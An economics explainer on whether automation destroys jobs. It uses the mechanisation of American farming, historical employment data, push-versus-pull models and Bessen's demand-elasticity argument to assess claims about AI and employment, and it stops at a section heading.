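# Does automation destroy or create jobs? The mechanisation of farming and the lump-of-labour fallacy

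## What is the argument from farming, and what does it claim about jobs?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. On farms it is called mechanisation. Reapers, tractors, milking machines and combine harvesters took over work that people had done by hand or with animals. Farming once occupied 80 to 90 percent of American workers and now occupies under 2 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*. The other leading economies went through a similar change.

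Most Americans who want work still have it. Economists have long cited the history of farm mechanisation against the fear that machines will leave people without jobs, and in 2026 investors, journalists and officials are applying it to artificial intelligence (AI). The history is strong evidence against some versions of that fear but has little bearing on others.

### The argument in steps

In its standard form the argument runs:

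1. Machines took over most of the work on farms.
2. Farms then needed far fewer people, and farm employment collapsed.
3. Over the same period total employment grew, because people found work in other industries.
4. So automation does not remove jobs for good, even when it empties the country's largest industry.
5. AI is a new kind of automation, so the same should happen again.

David George (2026), a general partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made an unusually confident version of the argument in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, written for the firm and published on 6 May 2026. He noted that farming accounted for roughly a third of American employment in the early twentieth century and about 2 percent by 2017. If machines put people out of work for good, he argued, "the tractor should have broken the labor market forever". Instead, farm output nearly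 tripled, and the workers moved into factories, shops, offices, hospitals and eventually software. George also accused his opponents of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistake of assuming that the total amount of work to be done is fixed. Fortune (2026) described the essay as the most expansive version so far of a case that the firm's founders had been making in public for months.

Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed*, also from 2026, gives the same history, with farming's share of the workforce falling from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000. It sums up: "The economy did not collapse. It reorganized." Despite its title, the article does not conclude that AI will also create more jobs than it destroys. Displaced workers used to move into jobs that needed human judgement, and the article raises the concern that AI may take over some of that judgement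 too.

George's sentence about the tractor gives a good counterexample to the claim that automation on a large enough scale always produces permanent mass unemployment, at least if machines caused much of the fall in farm work and people did not simply leave for better pay elsewhere. But it does not show that automation never has this effect. Extending the argument to a general rule, and then to AI, requires an explanation of why the other jobs appeared and a reason to think the same causes still apply. George's other cases (electrification, spreadsheets, travel agents) help, but they all come from a world in which people could still do a great deal that machines could not.

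Officials tend to make the argument more cautiously. In a February 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, accepted the lesson of history for the long run. But he said that in the short run AI may deeply disrupt labour markets and harm some workers. He thought the evidence so far best fitted a gradual transition, but he did not rule out a "jobless boom", in which AI improves and spreads so fast that much of the population becomes essentially unemployable.

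### The terms

Writers on both sides switch between several measures that can move in different directions, so the measures need to be defined first.

Displacement is the loss of tasks or jobs to machines. A milking machine displaces the person who milked by hand, whether or not that person finds other work. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. If a farmhand who milked six cows an hour by hand can milk thirty with the machine, labour productivity in milking has risen fivefold.

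An industry's employment share is the percentage of all workers who work in it. The share can fall while the number of workers in the industry rises. If 60 of a district's 100 workers farm, and a generation later 90 of its 300 workers do, the farm share has fallen from 60 to 30 percent even though the district has gained 30 farm workers. A falling share therefore does not by itself prove that anyone lost a job.

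The employment rate is the share of adults who have a job. The more familiar unemployment rate covers only people who are working or looking for work. An older farmhand who loses his job to a combine harvester and stops looking for work therefore lowers the employment rate without being counted as unemployed.

### The forecasts that the argument answers

The most quoted warning comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He first gave it in an interview in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on 28 May 2025, where he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He also described a possible future in which the economy grows by 10 percent a year while 20 percent of people have no job. Many people who cite the example of farming assume instead that fast growth and plentiful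 work go together.

The Axios article concedes that past technologies destroyed many jobs but created more in the long run, and that AI may do the same. It argues that the difference this time is the speed of the change and the number of industries AI could hit at once. So repeating that farm workers' descendants found jobs does not really answer the warning. A rebuttal has to show either that AI will spread slowly or that people can move between jobs quickly.

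Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Amodei's framing had shifted considerably, and that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had published an essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. This is evidence against the early end of the forecast, but it came fourteen months into a window of up to five years, so it cannot settle whether the rest of the forecast is right.

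Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has made a different prediction. In the version people now usually quote, he told the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington on 19 November 2025 (Borbon, *Elon Musk predicts work will be ‘optional,’ money ‘irrelevant’ due to AI*), "My prediction is that work will be optional." He compared a future job to a vegetable garden, which some people keep because they enjoy it, even though anyone can buy vegetables at the shop (Fortune, 2025). Headlines turned this into a forecast for the next 10 to 20 years, but his own wording was looser. He said he did not know what "long term" meant, and "maybe it's 10, 20 years or something like that" (Fox Business, *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*).

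Musk's forecast differs from the farming precedent he compares it to. Growing food did turn from most people's job into a hobby for gardeners, but the families who stopped growing food still had to buy it, mostly with wages from other work. A job is optional only for people whose income does not depend on having one, and the mechanisation of farming did not provide such an income.

### Keynes and "technological unemployment"

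The dispute is much older than AI. In 1930, during the Great Depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that readers would soon hear a great deal about a new disease, "technological unemployment". He meant unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He wrote that the great technical changes had so far mostly affected industry, and he expected farming to be next. Within his own lifetime, he thought, a quarter of the usual human effort might be enough for all of agriculture, mining and manufacturing.

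The phrase "technological unemployment" is probably a little older than Keynes's use of it, though histories often credit him with it, as does Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment?*, trace it to the economist Sumner Slichter, who used it in the *New Republic* in February 1928 after looking at falling employment in American factories and railways. Slichter thought the problem would be permanent, while Keynes called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment".

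Keynes's definition compares how fast we find ways to save labour with how fast we find new uses for it, and either could be faster. It doesn't assume a fixed amount of work, since it allows for new uses of labour, though these may come too slowly. His optimism rests on a separate judgement about the long run, which only partly matches the argument from farming. He did speak of readjustment and growing pains. But he also thought that within a hundred years people in rich countries might be four to eight times better off, with their basic needs met, and would prefer to spend their energies on something other than earning. Whatever work remained could then be shared out, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week.

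George cites the fifteen-hour week as a famous failure, and working hours have indeed come nowhere near it. The failure counts against Keynes's guess about when people would have enough, which he hedged by writing that the desire to be better off than one's neighbours may be insatiable. But it has no bearing on whether labour-saving machines can put people out of work for a time. Küsters and Schneider find that writers who invoke Keynes often confuse his account of unemployment around 1930, when people looked for jobs and could not find them, with his picture of leisure a century later, when they would no longer need to look.

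### Whose jobs, and for how long?

Much of the argument about AI and jobs is between people making claims of different scope. Küsters and Schneider read all 153 articles in twelve leading economics journals that mention technological unemployment, and found that the definitions were mostly brief and imprecise. As a result, the same finding, such as that members of one occupation lost their work after a machine arrived, can be used to prove either that technological unemployment exists or that it does not. They recommend always stating the scale and duration of the unemployment.

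The smallest loss from automation is the loss of a single task within a job. The milking machine took over milking, but the farmhand still fed the cows, mended the fences and called the vet. Radiology is a current example, since reading scans is one of several tasks in the job. Ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they did. Chicago Booth Review notes that software now does a good deal of that work, yet radiologists are in higher demand than before, partly because the population is ageing.

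Whole occupations sometimes disappear. The United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950, but the job has since gone (Conversable Economist, 2026). Village blacksmiths were common through much of the nineteenth century, but by 1900 they were too rare for the census to list separately. Farming is an entire industry with dozens of occupations, and it lost most of its jobs, though farm work did not disappear. The broadest claim concerns all jobs in the economy. The argument from farming relies on the fact that this total need not fall when an occupation or industry loses jobs.

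How long unemployment lasts is a separate matter. Even if an economy recovers after ten years of high unemployment, a forty-five-year-old farmhand may never recover.

Suppose a farmer buys a machine that halves the hours of labour the farm needs. The farmer can dismiss half the hands or keep them all on for half the week. Or the hands may accept lower wages, so that hiring them stays cheaper than running the machine. All three outcomes reduce the farmhands' income, but only the dismissals reduce the number of people with jobs.

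Sorted in this way, the claims look like this:

| Claim | Whose jobs | When and for how long | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's warning, in Axios | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs; 10 to 20 percent unemployment overall | Within one to five years; duration open | No job |
| Musk's prediction | Potentially everyone's | In perhaps 10 to 20 years, then lasting | People choose whether to work |
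| Keynes on technological unemployment | The economy's | Already under way in 1930; temporary | No job |
| Keynes on the fifteen-hour week | The economy's | Within about a century; lasting | Fewer hours |
| What George denies | The economy's | Permanent | No job |

George and Amodei contradict each other less than their language suggests. George denies that there will be permanent unemployment across the whole economy, but he grants that some jobs will vanish and that there will be "painful transitions". Amodei's numbers describe a spike in unemployment within a few years, so they could both be right. They do disagree about the long run, because Amodei worries in the same interview that a substantial part of the population may find it hard to contribute economically at all. The farming precedent counts against that worry, though how heavily depends on how closely AI resembles farm machinery.

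### Why a job total cannot show whether workers were harmed

The third step of the argument relies on total employment, which was higher in America after mechanisation than before. In a hypothetical county, 1,000 of the 1,250 adults have jobs. Machines then displace 200 farmhands, and a new factory hires 250 school-leavers and newcomers. Total employment rises from 1,000 to 1,050, even though none of the displaced farmhands ever works again. If the adult population has meanwhile grown to 1,400, the employment rate has fallen from 80 to 75 percent.

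The employment rate is the better of the two measures, but it too counts filled jobs and does not follow people. In George's example, payrolls at American travel agencies are about half what they were in 2000, while the national employment rate, adjusted for ageing, is about the same. George concludes that the former agents found work elsewhere. Perhaps most did, but the national rate would be the same if many of them had retired early or taken worse jobs while other people filled new ones. He adds that weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 to 99 percent of the average for all workers. Part of that may be a real rise for the agents who stayed, and part may be because the worst-paid agents left.

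Joseph Schumpeter, the economist known for "creative destruction", also argued in 1939 that during the American boom of the 1920s the economy as a whole had absorbed far more workers than technology displaced. But Küsters and Schneider quote him as adding that a loss of work that looks temporary in the statistics is often permanent for the person, and that a new job often comes only after much hardship and may be less skilled or less secure.

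Total employment can also mislead by falling when nobody is worse off, such as when farm children stay at school instead of working in the fields, or an old farmer can finally afford to retire. To find out whether mechanisation harmed farm workers, researchers have to follow the same people, and then their children, from before the machines arrived until well afterwards, and record their earnings as well as whether they had work.

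## How far did farm employment fall, and how much of the fall did machines cause?

Economic historians have estimates of the number of people in American farming back to 1800, though few records follow individual farm workers through their lives. The table's figures up to 1860 come from Weiss (1992), *U. S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860*, which made estimates state by state. Those from 1880 to 1960 come from Lebergott (1966), *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960*, an earlier series that covers the whole period to 1960. The figures for 1970 to 2000 come from Infoplease's *Farm and Nonfarm Labor Force, 1940–2005*. The farm figure for 2024 comes from FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* and includes forestry and fishing. The total for that year comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

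| Year | Farm workers (millions) | All workers (millions) | Farm share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1.27 | 1.71 | 74.4 |
| 1820 | 2.25 | 3.15 | 71.4 |
| 1840 | 3.88 | 5.78 | 67.2 |
| 1860 | 6.30 | 11.29 | 55.8 |
| 1880 | 8.92 | 17.39 | 51.3 |
| 1900 | 11.68 | 29.07 | 40.2 |
| 1910 | 11.77 | 37.48 | 31.4 |
| 1920 | 10.79 | 41.61 | 25.9 |
| 1930 | 10.56 | 48.83 | 21.6 |
| 1940 | 9.58 | 56.29 | 17.0 |
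| 1950 | 7.87 | 65.47 | 12.0 |
| 1960 | 5.97 | 74.06 | 8.1 |
| 1970 | 3.46 | 78.68 | 4.4 |
| 1980 | 3.36 | 99.30 | 3.4 |
| 1990 | 3.22 | 118.79 | 2.7 |
| 2000 | 2.46 | 136.89 | 1.8 |
| 2024 | 2.25 | 161.35 | 1.4 |

Between 1800 and 1910 the number of farm workers grew about ninefold, but their share of the workforce fell from 74 to 31 percent because the number of people in all other work grew almost sixtyfold.

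The number of farm workers began to fall only after 1910, and it is now about four fifths below its peak. Farming had about 3.4 million workers in both 1970 and 1995, but its share of total employment fell from 4.4 to 2.8 percent because employment elsewhere kept growing.

The sources are not fully comparable. Up to 1960 the figures cover the labour force, which includes the unemployed, and after that only people with jobs. For 1960, where the two sources overlap, Lebergott has about half a million more farm workers than Infoplease. Infoplease's figures also drop by 800,000 between 1999 and 2000, in the middle of a boom, almost certainly because the government changed how it classified industries.

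### Who counts as a farm worker

The early figures include much work that was not a job in the modern sense. Lebergott counted everyone aged ten and over who worked in farming, including owners, unpaid family members and hired hands. The official minimum age for a worker was later 14 and then, from 1947, 16, according to the Historical Statistics of the United States. A twelve-year-old who ploughed for his father would therefore be counted in 1880 but not in the official figures for 1960, which makes the fall look a little larger than it was. On the other hand, official definitions leave out unpaid housework. A farmer's wife who milked, churned and cooked for the harvest hands might or might not be counted as a farm worker, so the early figures may well miss some women's farm work.

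Enslaved people made up about a fifth of the American labour force in 1860, and a larger share of its farm workers. They had no job that they could quit or lose, so "employment" is a poor word for what the series measures before the Civil War. Including them also makes the size of the farm workforce harder to estimate. Lebergott assumed that around 90 percent of enslaved people aged ten and over in rural areas worked in farming. Weiss found from county returns for 1820 and 1840 that the share was closer to 75 percent, because many did other work on and around the plantations. That correction alone lowers the farm count for 1850 by 329,000 people. The county-level dataset *Rural Agricultural Workforce by County, 1800 to 1900* also relies on the assumption that enslaved women and men worked at the same rate.

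Weiss also made a correction in the other direction, moving 630,000 men into farming for 1850. They were among the many who had told the census only that they were labourers, all of whom earlier researchers had put outside farming. He checked this against the free states, where slavery could not distort the figures. Adding the labourers raised the 1850 share of farm workers in the rural population there from 15 percent to 19.6 percent, close to the average of 19.2 percent for 1870 to 1910.

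The two series differ most in 1800, when Weiss has 74 percent of workers in farming and Lebergott's later, revised figure is 83 percent. The "80 to 90 percent" that AI Frontiers gives for early America fits the revised Lebergott figure but not Weiss's. Weiss's series is probably better, because changes in his farm share over the century have a correlation of 0.91 with changes in the rural share of the population, compared with only 0.24 for Lebergott's.

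Seasonal work complicates the recent figures. The government's household survey records what people did in a particular week, and the yearly figure is an average of those weeks, so two people who each pick fruit for only half the year, and do no other farm work, count as one farm worker. The essay *What steam power and generative AI have in common* cites a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimate that about half of hired crop workers are unauthorised migrants. Household surveys probably miss some of them, so today's true figure may be somewhat above 1.4 percent.

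### Is it under one percent?

No count of all farm workers puts the American farm share of employment as low as the "under one percent" that writers sometimes give. Modelled estimates from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, put it at 1.57 percent in 2024 and 1.52 percent in 2025, according to HistorySaid's *United States Agriculture Employment*, which republishes them from the World Bank. The table stops at 2024 because a government shutdown prevented the October 2025 survey, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that the 2025 averages are therefore not strictly comparable with those for earlier years.

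Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2009), in *Structural Change out of Agriculture*, put farming's share of American GDP below one percent by 2000, when its share of workers was still about twice that or more.

A few places employ less than one percent of their workers in farming. In 2011 these were Singapore at 0.13 percent, Hong Kong at 0.25 and Macao at 0.40, according to HistorySaid's *United States*. All three are cities with hardly any farmland. Bahrain came next at 1.09 percent, and Britain was at 1.22. Counts that cover only employees can also be very low. Our World in Data warns that business surveys severely understate farming's share because they leave out unpaid family workers and the self-employed, such as American farmers who run their own farms.

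### Britain and South Korea

The farm share of employment fell much earlier in Britain than in the US. In 1800 it was already below half in Britain, but about three quarters in the US. Britain's share reached 10 percent by 1891, according to Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke. The US reached that level only in about 1955, when 6.45 million of its 62.17 million workers were in farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*.

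In Lebergott's figures, Britain had 2.02 million farm workers in 1851, 1.55 million in 1911 and 1.35 million in 1931. The figure for 1841 is only 1.52 million. The increase of a third over the next ten years looks more like a change in counting than a real rise in farm employment, so the true peak may have come before 1851.

Competition from American farms, as well as machines, helps explain the British fall. Between 1860 and 1880 farm employment dropped by about 15 percent in Britain and rose by more than 40 percent in America, and Lebergott describes American wheat flooding into markets "from Wales to Sicily". Some of the work that disappeared in Devon had moved to the prairies. American reaping machines may have helped put British farmhands out of work, but so did cheap land and railways.

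South Korea's farm share of employment fell much faster, by an average of 1.28 percentage points a year between 1965 and 2005, compared with 0.38 points in the US between 1820 and 1999. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke's averages imply that Korea's share dropped from about 60 percent to under 10 percent in those forty years. The same drop took the US 110 years, from 1850 to 1960. Farming is still a major employer elsewhere. Its average share of employment across 177 countries was 22 percent in 2023, according to *Employment in agriculture*.

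### What each machine took over

Cyrus McCormick patented the first important American harvest machine, the reaper, in 1834, and it spread quickly in the 1850s. It replaced men who cut standing grain using sickles and cradles (scythes with a wooden frame to catch the stalks). People still had to gather the cut grain and tie it into sheaves until mechanical binders arrived in the 1870s and 1880s.

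The threshing machine separates the grain from the stalk. Farm workers used to do this by hand, beating the crop with flails in the barn through the winter. Andrew Meikle built a successful machine in Scotland in the 1780s, and American farms began using threshers in the 1830s. In England, the loss of winter work helped set off riots in 1830.

A combine harvester reaps and threshes in one pass. Hiram Moore patented one in Michigan in 1836, but the early models needed large teams of horses and flat, dry land. Few farmers outside the far West used combines until smaller, tractor-drawn models reached the Great Plains in the 1920s. Cotton was much harder to mechanise, because the bolls ripen at different times and a machine must take the fibre and leave the plant. A commercially successful cotton picker came only in the 1940s and replaced people who had picked by hand.

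The tractor mainly replaced animals and the people who drove and looked after them. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, dates the first steam tractors to about 1870. These wheeled engines could plough and power a threshing machine, but they were expensive and sometimes exploded. According to *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, some early machines weighed over 30,000 pounds, and even in 1900 manufacturers sold only a few thousand steam tractors a year.

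Ford's Fordson of 1917 was small and cheap enough to change this, and by the early 1920s it accounted for about three quarters of American tractor sales. Gross shows that it was not a general-purpose tractor on a corn farm, although the same essay calls it one. It sat too low to pass over growing corn or cotton. A 1922 study he cites found that tractors of this type could do 77 percent of the field operations for common grains but only 38 percent for row crops. A corn farmer with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the rest of the work, and five or six could run the whole farm without one, so buying a tractor would have saved him almost nothing.

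International Harvester's Farmall, on general sale from 1925, solved the problem. It had high clearance, adjustable wheels and a shaft that could power other implements. Using county census data, Gross found that tractors spread fastest in wheat counties in the 1920s and in corn counties in the 1930s, once most new tractors were general-purpose models. Whether a machine displaces workers can therefore depend on the last few tasks it cannot do. He estimates that if early tractors had spread as quickly in corn country as in wheat country, by 1930 they would have saved labour equal to about 10 percent of Midwestern farm employment.

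The reaper and the thresher spread while the number of American farm workers was rising. They cut the labour needed per acre, but farmers were also cultivating new land, and the harvested area grew until 1920. It then levelled off, as Olmstead and Rhode (2001) point out in *Reshaping the Landscape*. Once the harvested area stopped growing, hours saved per acre led much more directly to fewer workers.

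### How many hours did the tractor save?

Olmstead and Rhode, who made the most useful estimate of how much farm labour the tractor replaced, concluded that by 1960 it was saving at least 3.44 billion hours a year compared with farming by horse. They built the figure from two periods because the USDA had made an estimate for 1944 but none after that.

| Source of the saving | Hours a year (billions) |
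|---|---|
| Field work, 1917–21 to 1944 | 0.94 |
| Care of horses and mules, 1917–21 to 1944 | 0.76 |
| Field work before the harvest, 1944 to 1959 | 1.16 |
| Care of horses and mules, 1944 to 1960, less extra tractor repairs | 0.58 |
| Total | 3.44 |

For the years after 1944, they calculated how many hours the major field crops of 1959 would have taken if each acre had needed as much labour as in 1944. The total was 3.67 billion hours more than farmers actually used, of which 1.55 billion were for work before the harvest, such as ploughing and cultivating, and 2.12 billion were for the harvest itself. The tractor's share of this saving is difficult to separate because the new combines and cotton pickers were either towed behind tractors or had tractor engines built in. For the low estimate, they credited the tractor with 75 percent of the saving before the harvest and none of the saving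 during it, which gives the 1.16 billion hours in the table.

At 2,000 hours per worker per year, 3.44 billion hours equal 1.72 million workers, or 27.3 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

The estimate is deliberately low. It assumes that a farm worker put in 2,000 hours a year, but the average was usually between 1,640 and 1,790. At 1,700 hours, the saving comes to about 2 million workers, or 32 percent of the fall. Olmstead and Rhode also give a more liberal estimate for the later period, which attributes to the tractor all of the labour saved before the harvest and a quarter of that saved during it. This raises the total to 4.35 billion hours, or about 35 percent of the fall at 2,000 hours a worker and about 41 percent at 1,700.

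The USDA estimated that by 1944 cars and trucks were saving farmers another 1.5 billion hours a year in hauling and travel, and that growing less feed for horses was saving about 1.1 billion more. If those savings lasted until 1960, adding them to the low estimate for the tractor brings the total to roughly half of the fall since 1910. Adding the rest of the 3.67 billion hours saved on field crops would bring it to about two thirds. That higher figure includes hours saved by weedkillers and better methods, but it leaves out those saved by machines in the barn, such as the milking machine.

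These figures compare the real 1960 with an imaginary one in which farmers worked similar land with horses. They don't measure how many people tractors put out of work. Without tractors, food would have cost more and farmers might have grown less of it, so some of those 1.72 million jobs might not have existed.

It is also unclear whether farmers bought tractors before or after their workers left. Olmstead and Rhode report that one of the tractor's main attractions was that farmers could finish work on time without relying on hired help, which was hard to find when they needed it. If a hired man left Iowa for a factory in Detroit and the farmer then bought a tractor, the tractor replaced his labour but did not cause him to leave.

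Most of the fall came from a drop in the number of farms, rather than from farms cutting their staff. The average farm had 2.1 workers in 1910 and 1.8 in 1960, counting both family and hired labour. Olmstead and Rhode roughly calculate that there would have been at least 956,000 more farms in 1960 without the tractor. So farm jobs probably disappeared more often because a family gave up its farm, or the children didn't take it over, than because a farmer dismissed a hired worker.

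### Labour push and labour pull

Economists call it labour push when workers leave farming because farming needs fewer of them, and labour pull when they leave because other work pays better. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke built a model that included both to find out which had mattered more.

The model has two sectors, farming and everything else, which they call manufacturing for short. Workers can move freely between the two, so wages are equal. Farm productivity is A and manufacturing productivity is M. Everyone needs a minimum amount of food, γ, however poor they are. Everyone also has a certain amount of non-farm goods, μ, without buying them, for instance because they wash clothes by hand at home. A last number, α, is the weight people give to food beyond the minimum. In the simplest case, where output is proportional to the number of workers, the model reduces to

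farm share of workers = (α + γ/A + αμ/M) / (1 + α)

A and M are both in denominators, so a rise in either lowers the farm share. When A rises, growing the minimum amount of food takes fewer workers. People do not eat twice as much when a farmer can grow twice as much (Engel's law, the finding that households spend a smaller share of their income on food as they grow richer), so the rise pushes some workers out of farming. When M rises, manufactured goods become cheap enough to replace what people made at home. People then spend more of their income on those goods, which pulls workers into manufacturing.

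With made-up numbers, let α be 0.05, γ be 1, μ be 4, A be 2 and M be 1. The farm share is then 71 percent. Doubling farm productivity lowers it to 48 percent, and doubling manufacturing productivity instead lowers it to 62 percent. In both cases real wages rise and farming's share of output falls, so someone who saw only those changes could not tell which sector had improved.

Prices do differ. In this simple case, the price of manufactured goods in terms of food is A divided by M. When farming improves, food becomes plentiful and a shirt costs more bushels of wheat, while improvements in manufacturing make it cost fewer. A falling relative price of manufactures therefore points to pull, and a strongly rising one points to push.

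In the full model, a small rise in the price of manufactures does not show which sector's productivity grew faster. Each extra worker in a sector adds less output than the one before, so as people move from farms to factories, the marginal product of labour rises in farming and falls in manufacturing. This raises the price of manufactures even when productivity grows equally fast in both sectors.

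In the US, the relative price of manufactures fell steadily until 1918, fluctuated until the end of the Second World War, and then rose. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke conclude that pull dominated before the First World War and push after the Second. Direct estimates of productivity, which most countries lack for so long a period, are consistent with this. Between 1820 and 1948, productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster outside farming than in it. From 1948 to 2002, it grew faster in farming, at 1.7 percent a year compared with 1.4 percent outside it.

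They then looked at 13 countries. South Korea and Japan are clear cases of pull. The relative price of manufactures fell by 3.25 percent a year in South Korea between 1965 and 2005, and by 2.42 percent a year in Japan between 1960 and 1990. In Britain it rose by 0.2 percent a year between 1820 and 1900, which is the ambiguous case. Across all the observations, the price fell by an average of only 0.28 percent a year, rising in about half of them and falling in the rest, so the average alone is weak evidence for pull.

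Prices also show only which sector's productivity grew faster, which may not be the sector whose growth moved more workers. In the made-up example above, doubling farm productivity moves more than twice as many people as doubling manufacturing productivity. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke tried to address this with a regression limited to periods when at least a tenth of a country's workers were still in farming. The farm share shrank by about 1.8 percent a year on average over the whole sample, and about 0.36 percentage points a year faster when manufactures were 10 percent cheaper relative to food. They took this as evidence that pull had the stronger effect at every stage of a country's development.

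The published version, *Structural Change Out of Agriculture* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke, 2011), covers 12 countries and finds that pull dominated until 1920 and push after 1960. The draft's main finding was that pull dominated on average. The published version also finds that pull mattered more in countries at an early stage of the move out of farming. Where the two versions differ, the later one deserves more weight.

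Both results depend on the assumption that countries grew most of their own food. In the model, better farming draws workers into agriculture in a small country that trades freely, because the country can export the surplus. The 2009 draft defends the assumption by noting that even the US, the main grain exporter of the late nineteenth century, sold less than 10 percent of its grain abroad. That defence is reasonable for America but much less convincing for Britain, where farm employment fell while the country imported large amounts of American wheat.

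Both tractors and hybrid corn raised farm productivity after the war, so machines account for only part of the push off the farm. A farmer may also mechanise because factory wages have drawn workers away and made hired hands expensive, in which case the machine is a result of people leaving.

### How much was job loss to machines?

About two thirds of the fall in farming's share of American employment since 1800 happened before 1920, when the pull of jobs elsewhere was the main cause. The number of farm workers grew for nearly all of that time. This part of the fall should not be counted as job loss to machines, although individual farmhands did lose work to reapers and threshers. Another quarter of the fall came between 1920 and 1960, and only about a tenth has come since then.

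Machines have a larger role if the fall is measured by the number of farm workers. That number fell by about 9.5 million between 1910 and 2024, and half of the fall came between 1920 and 1960, when tractors became dominant. The published results don't settle whether push or pull mattered more in those years.

Other evidence suggests that many people left farming by choice or never started. Porzio and Santangelo, in *Structural Change and the Supply of Agricultural Workers*, studied 52 countries and found that differences between generations account for more than half of the move out of farming. They argue that younger people had skills worth more elsewhere. Farm employment can fall in this way without anyone losing a job.

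Workers also leave farming faster when there are other jobs to go to. Storesletten, Zhao and Zilibotti (2019), in *Business Cycle during Structural Change*, found that the move out of farming speeds up in booms and slows in recessions. In America, the long fall in the farm share of employment was interrupted only during the Great Depression. Lebergott attributes the marked decline between 1930 and 1950 to more jobs elsewhere and to a cut in "disguised unemployment", meaning people who stayed on farms that did not need them. This pattern fits better with other jobs drawing workers away than with machines pushing them out, though booms are also when farmers can most easily afford machines.

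The tractor removed the need for at least 27 percent of the farm work lost between 1910 and 1960, and farm machinery as a whole probably removed the need for around half or more. The share of the loss that came from machines forcing out people who wanted to stay must be smaller. It could be much smaller, but national totals don't show by how much.

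## Why did cheaper food not create farm jobs when cheaper cloth created mill jobs?

In the nineteenth century, machines saved labour slightly faster in factories than on farms. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, reports that output per hour grew by 2.3 to 2.6 percent a year in American corn, oats and wheat between 1840–60 and 1900–10, by 3 percent a year in cotton textiles from 1820 to 1900, and by 3 percent a year in steel from 1860 to 1900. Yet mill employment soared, while farming's share of the workforce fell from 67 percent in 1840 to 31 percent in 1910. Labour-saving machines therefore do not always cut jobs in the industries that adopt them.

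The number of farm workers roughly tripled over those years, so the puzzle at first is about farming's share of all jobs. Productivity probably grew more slowly across all farms than in grain, because workers still picked cotton and milked most cows by hand. This slower growth makes the contrast with the mills sharper.

Bessen, an economist at Boston University, thinks the difference lay in how customers responded to lower prices.

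### The employment formula

His model covers a single industry, small enough that it does not affect wages elsewhere. Suppose L workers each make A yards of cloth an hour, so that output is A × L. Competition pushes the price of a yard down to what the labour costs:

p = w/A

Here w is the hourly wage. A weaver who earns $1 an hour and makes two yards in that hour produces cloth at 50 cents a yard. With a better loom she makes four yards, and the price falls to 25 cents. (The model leaves out the cost of yarn and looms.)

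Customers buy a quantity D(p) that depends on the price. The mills make what customers buy, so D(p) = A × L, and therefore

L = D(p)/A

In this formula, higher productivity A lowers L by reducing the labour needed per yard, but it also lowers the price, which raises D(p). Which effect is larger depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Economists often write it with a minus sign. USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Demand Analysis* gives −0.58 for apples, so a one percent rise in their price cuts purchases by 0.58 percent. If productivity rises by one percent, the price falls by about one percent, purchases rise by ε percent, and each yard takes one percent less labour. Employment therefore changes by ε − 1 percent, growing if ε is above one and shrinking if it is below.

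For larger changes, if the elasticity stays constant, doubling productivity multiplies purchases by 2^ε and employment by 2^(ε − 1). An industry that starts with 1,000 workers ends up like this:

| Price elasticity | Purchases | Workers afterwards | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Up 23 percent | 616 | Down 38 percent |
| 1 | Double | 1,000 | None |
| 1.5 | Up 183 percent | 1,414 | Up 41 percent |

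The formula does not include the speed of the change. If demand is elastic, faster progress creates jobs faster. Bessen, in *Automation and jobs*, points out that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates in the nineteenth century, when both industries were hiring, and in the late twentieth, when both were shedding workers. That is good evidence that the pace of automation alone does not determine whether an industry gains or loses jobs, though pace still matters a great deal to a worker who has to find other work.

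### Why demand stops responding

The elasticity of demand for a product can change. Bessen borrows an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who noted in 1844 that people put different values on different uses of the same thing. When stone gets cheaper, people who already build with it save money, and others start using it instead of brick or to pave roads.

In the early nineteenth century the average American adult had one set of clothing. As cloth got cheaper, people bought a second set, then a third, and later curtains and upholstery. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and when the price of cloth fell further they bought only a little more.

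A made-up example shows how this makes employment rise and then fall. A family has uses for 100 yards of cloth, with values spread evenly from $0 to $10 a yard. It buys cloth for every use worth more than the price. Weavers earn $1 an hour, so a yard that sells for $8 takes eight hours to make.

| Price of a yard | Yards bought | Hours of weaving | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 20 | 160 | 4 |
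| $5 | 50 | 250 | 1 |
| $2 | 80 | 160 | 0.25 |
| $1 | 90 | 90 | 0.11 |

The technology improves with each row of the table, but the work it creates peaks where the elasticity is one. This pattern does not depend on spreading the values evenly. Bessen proves that the elasticity also passes from above one to below one as the price falls if the values follow a normal, lognormal or exponential distribution.

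The relevant price here is the price relative to wages. People can need to work far fewer hours to buy food or cloth even when its price in the shops hardly changes.

### Cotton, steel and cars

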